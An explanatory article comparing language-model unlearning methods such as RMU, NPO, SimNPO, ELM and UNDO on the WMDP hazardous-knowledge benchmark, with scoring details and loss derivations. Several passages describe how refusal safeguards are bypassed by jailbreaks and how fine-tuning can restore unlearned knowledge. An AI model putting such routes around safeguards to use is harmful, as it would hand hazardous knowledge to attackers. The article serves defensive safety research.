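# How Language Model Unlearning Methods Compare on the WMDP Hazardous-Knowledge Benchmark

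## What WMDP measures and how unlearning is scored on it

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. Researchers start with a base model, which is the model before unlearning, and prepare two sets of text. The forget set contains the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set is used during training to preserve its other abilities. Utility is the model's performance on everything it should still do, and almost every dispute about unlearning methods concerns how much utility the model loses for a given amount of forgetting.

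The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure how much of this knowledge a language model has and to test methods for removing it. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which became the standard point of comparison.

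Developers mostly handle dangerous requests by training models to refuse them, but users have found many ways around refusals, known as jailbreaks. A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can't provide it even when a jailbreak succeeds. Li and colleagues envisioned a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, applies unlearning before giving the public access, and perhaps lets vetted virologists or security professionals use the base model. They did not expect the same protection for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can train the knowledge back in.

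### Why there is no reference model

Unlearning began with privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their records, the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them. The exact test of success is to compare that model with one retrained from scratch without the records.

Some benchmarks for language models keep this standard by using made-up data. One of these, TOFU, has 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. A model can know about these authors only from the fine-tuning that introduced them, so researchers can use little compute to train a second copy that never saw the authors to be forgotten. They then test statistically whether the unlearned and retrained copies give answers with the same distribution. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on both TOFU and WMDP, which needed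 quite different measurements. For WMDP, it reports only accuracy on the questions.

A model learns about virology from papers, textbooks, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and nobody has a list of the documents responsible for its hazardous knowledge. Even with such a list, researchers would have to repeat the whole pretraining of each base model without those documents to get a true reference. An unlearning experiment on WMDP therefore has no retrained copy to match, and nobody knows exactly what such a copy would score. Researchers instead use the chance level of 25%, the expected accuracy of choosing uniformly at random among four options.

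### The questions and what they approximate

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built WMDP with the data company Scale AI and a consortium. The consortium included more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners, according to the center's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The work cost over $200,000. Academics and consultants in each field first wrote threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

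| Part | Questions | What they cover | Usual target of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | Virology, past bioweapons, reverse genetics, enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, access to pathogens | Yes |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | Background knowledge, reconnaissance, finding vulnerabilities, exploitation, keeping control of a compromised machine | Yes |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | General knowledge, sourcing, synthesis, purification, analysis, deployment, avoiding detection | No |

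Publishing questions on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous, so WMDP tests closely related knowledge instead. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science that any student should have, expert knowledge near the dangerous material, and the dangerous material itself. WMDP's questions come from the middle level and cover precursors, neighbours or components of the real hazard. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover one of these without describing the whole weapon. This approach relies on the assumption that a model that loses the middle level of knowledge will also lose the most hazardous level.

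There is one direct check of that assumption. While writing the biosecurity questions, the team judged 122 too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private set as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts of the same sort. But the check covered only one model and one unlearning method, and the set is so small that a random guesser's score would typically vary by about four points. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public ones. The check doesn't show whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

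Li and colleagues wrote that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They drew a stronger conclusion from a low score, which they said likely means the model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That conclusion seems reasonable for a base model, but it is an assumption for a model that someone has just trained to score low. Much of the later research on WMDP in effect tests this assumption.

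The Bio and Cyber parts also test different things. Most Bio questions ask for a fact. In Cyber, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions fall under discovering vulnerabilities and building attacks, and many of these require the model to interpret assembly code, a function or a network packet. A model that has the relevant hacking knowledge can still fail such a question because it interprets code poorly. Base models also start with lower scores on Cyber. Zephyr-7B gets 63.7% on Bio and 44.0% on Cyber, which are 39 and 19 points above chance, so the same drop in points removes about twice as large a share of the above-chance score on Cyber.

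Unlearning experiments usually leave out chemistry. Li and colleagues thought WMDP-Chem was useful for measuring hazard but were unsure that unlearning it would be worth the damage to general capabilities, and they did not try it. They also released forget text only for biology and cybersecurity, so a group that wanted to unlearn chemistry would have to assemble its own. Two years later, Koh and colleagues still unlearned only biology and cybersecurity.

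### One scoring run

The standard procedure is easiest to follow with an example. This question is invented and is not in WMDP:

> Which part of a plant takes up most of its water?
>
> A. The flower
> B. The root
> C. The leaf
> D. The seed

An evaluation program begins each biology prompt with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about biology follow. It then gives the question and four options, and ends with the word "Answer:". The prompt is zero-shot, meaning that it contains no solved examples. Li and colleagues used a widely shared program, lm-evaluation-harness version 0.4.2, because small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's accuracy and they wanted every group to use the same wording.

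To score a question, the program uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (word or piece of a word), rather than having it write an answer. It compares the probabilities for A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's choice. Suppose the model gives 0.22 to A, 0.31 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.05 to D, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens. The program records B, which is the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions in the part that the model gets right. After unlearning, this accuracy is the forget score, and lower is better.

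This kind of letter scoring depends only on which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the correct answer to a biology question is B, but unlearning has disrupted the model so much that it gives a meaningless token a probability of 0.99, A 0.004, B 0.003, and C and D less. The program records A and marks the question wrong, even though the model was very unlikely to write "A" and B was a close second among the letters.

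A model that picks letters uniformly at random will score 25% on average. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is the number of questions. This is about 1.2 percentage points on Bio and 1.0 on Cyber, so a random guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% on Bio about 95% of the time. A model that always answers C also scores near 25%, provided the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. An even spread can't be assumed. The Cyber set had to be corrected three days after the paper first appeared because of a fault in how the options had been shuffled. Clues in the wording of the options can also let a model without the knowledge score above 25%.

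A low forget score is easy to get by itself, since a model with random weights would have one. The unlearned model is therefore also tested for utility, usually on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, scored by the same letter comparison. The overall MMLU average can hide damage close to the forgotten topic, because a collapse in two subjects barely changes an average over 57. For this reason, Li and colleagues also reported four nearby subjects separately: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security.

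Like WMDP, MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can choose the right letter and still be unable to write a sentence. MT-Bench tests writing by giving the model open-ended requests over more than one turn of conversation. Another model, GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' experiments, grades the replies from 1 to 10. Results on the two tests can differ widely. In the first published comparison, an older method called SCRUB lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score only moderately, from 58.1% to 51.2%, but its MT-Bench grade fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

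No agreed formula combines the forget score and the utility scores into one number. Nearly every method has a setting that trades one for the other, and a stronger setting lowers both. One way to handle this is to hold utility fixed, as Koh and colleagues did. They tuned each method until MMLU accuracy was close to 35%, then compared the forget scores. This ranks the methods fairly at that accuracy, but the loss of utility is large. Their 3-billion-parameter base model scored 45% on MMLU, so every method had already removed about half of the model's margin over chance. The ranking might be different at 44%. Koh and colleagues also reported no MT-Bench grades for these models.

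### The text the model trains on

None of the WMDP questions appear in the training data used for unlearning. Li and colleagues wanted unlearning methods to generalize, so the questions test whether a model trained on a limited sample of hazardous text has lost the whole area of knowledge around it.

For biology, the forget set consists of biomedical research papers from PubMed, including those the experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for passages matching a list of offensive hacking terms. They then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable technical detail it contained, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget set and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity one. The cybersecurity set is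 also less closely related to the benchmark questions, because its text came from a keyword search and the question writers did not work from it.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set for RMU, and it has remained the usual choice. They also built retain sets of harmless text from the same fields as the forget sets. The biology one samples general biology papers, leaving out anything in the forget set and anything that matches keywords from the question topics. The cybersecurity one comes from GitHub searches on subjects like databases and operating systems. They used neither for RMU because they found that it worked better with retain text quite unlike the forget text. Similar text tended to teach the model the forgotten material again.

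The training uses Wikitext as the retain set and papers on dangerous viruses as the forget set, so nothing in it distinguishes hazardous virology from introductory virology. Li and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and released their unused retain sets, hoping that later methods could separate the two more precisely.

### Two versions of the paper

WMDP has had two question counts, and Li and colleagues' unlearning method has had two names. In the Center for AI Safety's March 2024 announcement, which is still online, the benchmark had 4,157 questions and the method was called CUT. In the version published at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, the benchmark has 3,668 questions and the method is called RMU.

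WMDP was revised on 23 April 2024. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* code page, the revision fixed formatting and character-encoding errors and removed 489 questions. These were some Cyber questions that were too long to process conveniently in batches and some Bio questions that had too little potential for misuse. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out the Bio questions.

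The method changed at the same time, from CUT to RMU. CUT pushed the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a direction chosen to make them resemble a novice's. Ablations showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from making the activations larger. RMU uses a random direction instead and does about as well.

Later work uses the revised set. The downloadable copy has about 3,670 rows, and Koh and colleagues in 2026 gave the same breakdown of 1,273, 1,987 and 408. Scores from March and most of April 2024 are based on a somewhat different set of questions and are not strictly comparable with later ones. The revised paper still includes a few of these older scores because Li and colleagues carried over two experiments from the first release without rerunning them. One was a sweep over many settings of each method on Zephyr-7B, and the other tested whether fine-tuning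 brings the cybersecurity knowledge back.

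## Methods that train on the model's outputs: gradient, preference and distillation losses

Unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. A large group of methods computes this loss from the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. RMU, in contrast, computes its loss from internal activations. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods of both kinds on WMDP and wrote them all in one form:

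total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Training computes the forget loss on the forget set and the retain loss on the retain set. The weight λ is zero or more, and a larger λ protects the model's other abilities more.

In the losses below, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole passage y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base model's probability for the same passage, p₀(y), stays fixed, and |y| is the number of tokens in the passage. When the passage is an answer to a question, both probabilities are conditional on the question.

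The retain loss is usually −log p(y), the same loss as in pretraining. Some methods instead penalize KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution on retain text is from the base model's. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Gradient ascent and GradDiff

A model learns a passage by lowering −log p(y). Gradient ascent runs this in reverse and raises it, so the forget loss is:

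forget loss = log p(y)

Training lowers this loss by making the passage less likely. The loss is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A method that tries to maximize the ordinary prediction loss therefore never reaches a maximum.

Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. Each token has a raw score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability p. The slope of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. Ordinary training pushes the logit up with this strength, which weakens as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent pushes the logit down with the same strength, which grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. Because the same weights support everything else the model does, the extra pushing damages unrelated abilities.

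Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate. When they tried it on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, utility quickly fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. The match with a retrained model improved briefly, then worsened. The best match came at the sixth training step when they removed 1% of the authors, but the right stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern. Choosing when to stop is harder on WMDP, because there is no retrained model to compare with and the forget score would look good throughout the collapse.

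GradDiff adds the retain loss to gradient ascent. This helps, but the forget term can still lower the total loss without limit. Suppose λ is 1 and a training step raises the prediction loss by 3 on forget text and by 2 on retain text. The total loss falls by 1, even though the model has become much worse at ordinary text.

In *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent alone reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.62 to 0.00 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors in the TOFU dataset, while GradDiff reduced it only to 0.56. But the GradDiff model still behaved differently from one retrained without those authors, with a p-value below one in a hundred million on a statistical test.

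### NPO: gradient ascent with a brake

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method for training chatbots called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget passage as a dispreferred response and dropped the preferred one. If r is the ratio p(y)/p₀(y), the NPO loss is:

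forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

The researcher chooses β, a positive number. The ratio r is 1 at first, because training starts from the base model, and falls as the passage becomes less likely. The loss approaches zero as r does, and it can't go below zero.

The gradient shows what this changes. The derivative of log(1 + r^β) with respect to r is βr^(β−1)/(1 + r^β). Since p₀ is fixed, the gradient of r with respect to the model's weights is r times the gradient of log p(y). Multiplying these together with the factor 2/β gives:

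gradient of the NPO loss = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of log p(y)

The last factor is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. The bracketed term is a weight that equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward zero as the passage becomes unlikely.

For example, with β = 0.1, when a passage is a tenth as likely as it was under the base model, r^β is 0.79 and the weight is 0.89, so NPO's gradient is almost as large as gradient ascent's. When r is 10⁻¹⁰, r^β is 0.1 and the weight is only 0.18. Long passages can reach ratios this small because p(y) is a product over many tokens. If every token becomes 11% less likely, r is about 10⁻¹⁰ for a 200-token passage and about 0.1 for a 20-token passage. NPO can therefore give very different weights to two passages that the model has forgotten equally well per token.

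A larger β makes the weight fall sooner as r decreases. With β = 1, the weight is 0.18 when r is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that when NPO trains a simple classifier, the distance of the weights from their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. On TOFU, the NPO model became closer to the retrained model and then stayed as close for several epochs, while gradient ascent collapsed.

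In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) got worse results from NPO on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books. At first NPO barely changed the model's behaviour on the forget set, then it briefly began to unlearn, and soon afterwards the model collapsed. They argued that neither gradient ascent nor NPO has a point at which training should settle. This is correct even though the NPO loss has a lower bound, because the model can reach that bound only by giving the passage a probability of exactly zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability down, and NPO only slows this compared with gradient ascent.

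Dong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for NPO. But their result is probably the better guide to WMDP, because MUSE's long documents resemble WMDP's research papers more than TOFU's short answers do.

### SimNPO: no reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to NPO's use of the base model as a reference. At the start of training, r is 1 and so the weight is 1 for every passage, however well the base model had learned it. NPO therefore behaves like gradient ascent in its early steps and can lose utility before the weight falls enough to slow the updates.

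Their alternative, SimNPO, removes p₀ and averages over the passage's length:

forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/|y|) × log p(y) − γ)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss requires stronger forgetting when the margin γ is above zero, but Fan and colleagues found that this hurt utility and normally set γ to zero. When γ is zero and q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the passage, the loss becomes (2/β) × log(1 + q^β), which is the NPO loss with q in place of r. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2q^β/(1 + q^β) and divided by |y|.

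If the base model gives the tokens in one passage an average probability of 0.8 and the tokens in another 0.2, SimNPO with β = 2.5 starts with weights of 0.73 and 0.035, before dividing by length. NPO would start with a weight of 1 for both. SimNPO therefore concentrates on text the model can predict, which is sensible if predictability is a sign of knowledge.

Fan and colleagues tested this by training a model on only half of a TOFU forget set, then using each method to unlearn both halves. They measured forgetting by the p-value from a comparison with a retrained model, where higher is better and anything above 0.05 counts as meaningful. NPO scored 0.00 on the half the model had memorized and 0.47 on the half it hadn't. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both and kept more utility. This is good evidence that the bias is real, at least for short answers about invented people.

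NPO tends to unlearn long passages faster than short ones because the gradient of log p(y) sums contributions from every token. The length normalization corrects this by dividing by |y|. It should matter less on WMDP, where researchers usually cut the documents into pieces of similar length. If all the pieces had the same length, the division would only rescale the forget loss, which a different λ and learning rate could offset.

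For WMDP, Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on the biology forget set for 125 steps with λ set to 5. SimNPO preserved more MMLU accuracy than NPO, but both lost more than RMU. Fan and colleagues attributed this to RMU changing only three layers, while the other two methods changed the whole model. If they are right, the results depend partly on which weights the researchers chose to train. OPTML-Group has also released a SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for WMDP.

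### Refusals as the preferred answer

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO teach a model what to avoid but give it nothing to write instead. "I don't know" training, or IDK, supplies a replacement:

forget loss = −log p(refusal given the question)

Training a model to refuse is ordinary training on new text. The loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as refusals become likely, so training doesn't diverge the way gradient ascent does. But it lowers the probability of the real answer only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely.

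DPO uses both responses. Let r₁ be the ratio of the current model's probability to the base model's for the refusal, and r₂ the same ratio for the real answer. The loss is:

forget loss = −(1/β) × log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

NPO removes the term with r₁ from the DPO loss and doubles the result. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. A model can widen this gap by making the refusal more likely, the answer less likely, or both, so a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the answer has become much less likely.

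These methods need question-answer pairs, but WMDP's forget sets consist of research papers and material from GitHub, which must be converted first. Hu, Rostami and colleagues left DPO out of several tests in *SHRED* (2026) because free-form documents don't come with such pairs. In *DUET* (2026), Zhong, Yang and Zhu converted the WMDP material by having a small Llama model write 200 questions for biology and 200 for cybersecurity.

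Conversion can help other methods as well. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first tried to unlearn from WMDP's original text but had difficulty with methods other than RMU, especially in biology. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differed in too many ways. A model could distinguish a research paper from a Wikipedia article by its style, get a low loss on both, and still answer the benchmark questions. They therefore had Gemini Flash, a Google model, write questions and answers from the forget and retain corpora and from Wikipedia, so that the main remaining difference was the subject. Their explanation was a guess, but it suggests that a method's poor WMDP result may partly reflect the format of its training data.

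Training a model on refusals risks making it refuse too often. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with IDK or DPO also answered commonsense questions with "I don't know". A good retain set should limit this, but it would have to contain harmless questions and answers close to the forbidden subject, and Wikitext has none.

### ELM: matching a shifted distribution

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. For unlearning, the teacher's probabilities have to leave out the hazardous knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELM, a method that constructs such target probabilities from the base model itself.

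ELM runs the base model on a hazardous passage three times: with no prefix, with a prefix presenting the text as an expert's, and with one presenting it as a novice's. For each possible next token x, it computes:

target(x) ∝ p₀(x) × [p₀(x after the novice prefix) / p₀(x after the expert prefix)]^η

The symbol ∝ means ELM rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponent η sets the strength of the shift. Suppose the base model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and an everyday word 0.1. Relative to the expert prefix, the novice prefix halves the technical term's probability and doubles the everyday word's. With η = 1, the products are 0.3 and 0.2, so the technical term is still more likely. With η = 2, they are 0.15 and 0.4, so the everyday word becomes more likely.

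Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, which makes the target very different from what a novice would write. If the ratio in brackets is 1.01 for one token and 0.99 for another, raising both to the power of 500 makes the first about 22,000 times larger than the second. That can outweigh almost any difference in the original probabilities. The target then puts nearly all its weight on whichever token gains most from the novice prefix, even if that token makes little sense in context. They noted that their outputs sometimes lacked coherence and that the shift may be too aggressive in some cases.

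The full ELM loss has three terms. The erase term is the cross-entropy between the student's output and the shifted target on forget text. This term is lowest when the two distributions match, so minimizing it does not push the student past the target. The retain term keeps the student close to the base model on other text. The fluency term trains the student on continuations sampled from the shifted distribution, which follow a standard line saying that the subject is harmful and suggesting a more pleasant one. The two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, did about as well without the fluency term.

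The results depend on this combination. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the retain term, Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy fell to 23.6% and its MT-Bench grade to 1.2, so the model had lost nearly all its general ability. A fixed target gives training an end point but doesn't confine the damage to one subject.

ELM also restricts which weights can change. It trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on four of the model's early layers. Gandikota and colleagues tried using the same loss to train Zephyr-7B's layers directly. MMLU accuracy fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with the adapters, and the MT-Bench grade was 3.4 instead of 7.1. The 11-point gap in MMLU therefore came from how freely the weights could change. This supports Fan, Liu and colleagues' explanation of RMU's advantage over NPO. It also means that we often can't tell which loss is better by comparing two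 named methods.

### UNDO: unlearn, add noise, distil

Lee and colleagues first tested the limits of training on outputs. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an oracle model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

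The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something useful for Korean that its outputs no longer showed. This is a problem for every method that only changes outputs, even one that does so perfectly. The size of the effect may differ for virology in a larger model, since these models had about 100 million parameters and the forgotten knowledge was an entire language. But a similar experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern.

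A randomly initialized student is expensive to train. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, is a compromise with three steps:

1. Unlearn the base model with an existing method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage its weights. This is the student.
3. Distil the teacher into the student on general text until the student recovers the teacher's abilities.

For the teacher they used RMU or MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text. The damage in the second step follows this formula:

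student weights = (1 − α) × teacher weights + α × s × random weights

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and s scales the noise. With both at 1, the student starts from scratch. In the language and arithmetic experiments, a larger α slowed relearning but required more distillation.

On WMDP, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and s to 0, which shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. They distilled Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on about 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in its original pretraining. This only partly repaired the model. MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and students with a larger α did not recover. The language and arithmetic experiments had used α = 0.6 and needed roughly 35% and 20% of the pretraining data, respectively. The WMDP experiment is therefore a weak test of UNDO as a developer with far more compute would use it, but it does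 show how much accuracy the method loses when compute is limited.

### Self-distillation toward an edited target

Several recent methods distil a model into itself after editing its probabilities. Dong and colleagues' UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of each actual next token in the forget text and trains the model to match the result. If the token had a probability of 0.9 and the amount is 3, its target probability is 0.31. Another token that had 0.05 rises to 0.35 and becomes the most likely. Hu and colleagues' SHRED edits only the least predictable tokens in a passage, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. The other tokens keep their original probabilities and serve in place of a retain set. Zhong and colleagues' DUET uses the same model as a teacher, with a prompt telling it to act as if it had never learned the subject. Without the prompt, the student learns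 to match the teacher's highest logits for the first token of the reply, which mostly belong to tokens that begin a refusal.

All of these methods have a fixed target, so they should be more stable than gradient ascent. SHRED was tested on four other benchmarks and may transfer poorly to WMDP, because it assumes that the model has memorized the forget text and that the text's unpredictable tokens therefore carry memorized facts. A base model may never have memorized a given virology paper, in which case an unpredictable token may be one the model doesn't know.

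### What the objectives predict for WMDP

These losses mostly train on passages or open questions, while WMDP looks at the four letters after "Answer:". Any prediction has to assume that the change carries over from one to the other. With that caveat, the losses suggest quite different behaviour:

| Objective | Likely reply to a hazardous question | Likely letter probabilities | Where utility should suffer |
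|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff | Gibberish or repetition | All tiny, in nearly arbitrary order | Everywhere, including writing |
| NPO, SimNPO | Fluent wrong answers if training is mild, repetition if it is strong | Lower and flatter | Nearby subjects first, then writing |
| MaxEnt | Random tokens | Nearly equal | Nearby subjects |
| IDK, DPO, DUET | A refusal | Small, but possibly in the original order | Harmless questions that the model now refuses |
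| ELM | A fluent change of subject | Flattened, or tilted against the right answer | Nearby subjects |
| UNDIAL, SHRED | A plausible wrong answer | The right letter loses some of its lead | Mostly nearby subjects |
| UNDO | Similar to its teacher's | Similar to its teacher's | All subjects, until distillation repairs them |

Refusal training could look much worse on WMDP than it does in conversation. Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, the correct letter B 0.03, and each of the other letters less than 0.01. In a chat it would almost always refuse, but letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, so B counts as a correct answer. A model could therefore refuse every hazardous question in a chat and keep the base model's forget score. That score would still show that the knowledge is there for a jailbreak to reach.

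Gradient ascent can collapse a model until it writes only meaningless tokens. Such a model would score near chance on WMDP, much like a working model that knew no virology, so readers can't distinguish the two by that score alone.

The expectation that NPO will produce fluent wrong answers comes from TOFU, where models trained with NPO and a retain loss wrote sentences in the usual form but with incorrect details. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both utility and how closely the model matched a retrained one. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the retain text preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. This is plausible because TOFU's retain and forget sets contain the same kind of questions and answers. Wikitext, the retain text for WMDP, has little in common with either a virology paper or an exam question. NPO should therefore produce more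 broken text on WMDP than it did on TOFU, even where the forget scores look good.

If the effect of ELM's training on passages carried over fully to multiple-choice questions, the model would score below the 25% expected from guessing. An expert prefix should raise the probability of the correct letter and a novice prefix should lower it, so the training target would penalize the correct letter in particular. A model that had never learned the material could not avoid the right answers so reliably. ELM's published Bio score for Zephyr-7B is about 30%, so the effect seems to carry over only in part.

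Utility tests also miss some kinds of damage. A model that refuses harmless biology questions can still choose the right multiple-choice answers and keep its full MMLU score. Another could write well on MT-Bench, whose requests rarely concern virology, and still produce nonsense about an ordinary flu vaccine. Gandikota and colleagues checked for such nonsense by having each model write replies to WMDP questions and measuring how predictable the text was to another language model. On Zephyr-7B, ELM's replies had a perplexity of 10.9 and RMU's 24.8, where lower means more natural text. But fluent text can score well on this measure even if it is irrelevant. When they asked an ELM model about a viral protein's role in cancer, its reply drifted to computer viruses and a video game.

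## Methods that change internal activations, and methods trained against recovery

A language model first converts each token of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, using information from earlier tokens. A final matrix converts the last vector into logits, which determine the output probabilities. The vectors between layers are the model's activations. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

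An activation is a vector, with a length, called its norm, and a direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The methods below apply a loss directly to the model's activations on forget text, which in turn changes its outputs. A loss on outputs constrains only the probabilities, so training can make any internal changes that produce them. In the formulas, h is a token's activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the base model's activation for the same token at the same layer.

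### RMU step by step

Li and colleagues built RMU from these steps:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale it to a length of one. This vector, u, stays the same throughout training.
2. Choose a layer and a scale c. The target for forget text is c × u.
3. On forget text, measure the squared distance between h and the target at the chosen layer, averaged over tokens.
4. On retain text, measure the squared distance between h and h₀ at the same layer, and multiply it by a weight α.
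5. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to lower the sum. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, alternate between them.

The full loss is:

total loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They trained only the MLPs in three layers, because they believed MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, encode the model's knowledge. The other 29 layers keep their original weights. The loss doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so training doesn't use the 25 layers above the seventh.

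Both terms have a minimum of zero, and the pull on an activation weakens as it approaches its target, so RMU has an end point, unlike gradient ascent. The large α also heavily penalizes drift on retain text. If a forget activation starts out short compared with c, its loss is about 6.5², or 42. Moving a retain activation by only 0.19 adds the same amount of loss.

RMU's predecessor, CUT, chose the direction of its target activations by subtracting the model's activations under an expert prompt from those under a novice prompt, the same contrast ELM later applied to output probabilities. RMU keeps the length of CUT's target, which produced the gains, but not its direction. On Yi-34B, a larger chat model, activations on forget text grew sharply after about 200 training steps. Activations on harmless biology and computing text stayed close to the base model's, even though training included neither.

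Making the activation vector longer probably does damage because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. When one component is much larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the others, including whatever distinguished one sentence from another.

The random vectors resemble one another because all their entries are positive. Any two have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while two directions drawn uniformly at random would have a similarity near 0. The comparison with CUT showed only that one narrow family of directions works as well as the novice direction, and other directions may have different effects.

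### Why the chosen letters become nearly random

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what a successful RMU model should do. They assumed that every token of a hazardous text has the activation c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. Let g stand for all the later layers, W for the final matrix and J for the derivative of g at c·u. Then:

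logits ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

The first term is identical for every hazardous question, since c and u are constants. Only the second term, a small error, can vary. Suppose the constant term gives the letters A, B, C and D logits of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. If the error shifts each logit by about 0.3, the letter with the highest logit changes from question to question for reasons unrelated to the correct answer. If the error shifts them by 0.01, the model picks B every time. Either way, the score is about 25%, provided the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters.

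Dang and colleagues treated ε as pure noise. In a real model, ε can still depend on the question and carry some information about the answer, which may be one reason Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on Bio after RMU rather than 25%.

As a check, they had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 Bio and Cyber questions and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU, these logits were generally lower and more tightly clustered. This fits the theory, but many other kinds of damage would also lower a model's confidence.

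The model can still process other text because RMU trains the same three layers to produce c·u on virology papers and h₀ on Wikipedia. The layers can do both only by responding to features that differ between the two kinds of text, and the subject's vocabulary is a likely one. RMU therefore seems to train something like a subject detector that scrambles the activation when it detects the subject. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, both before and after unlearning.

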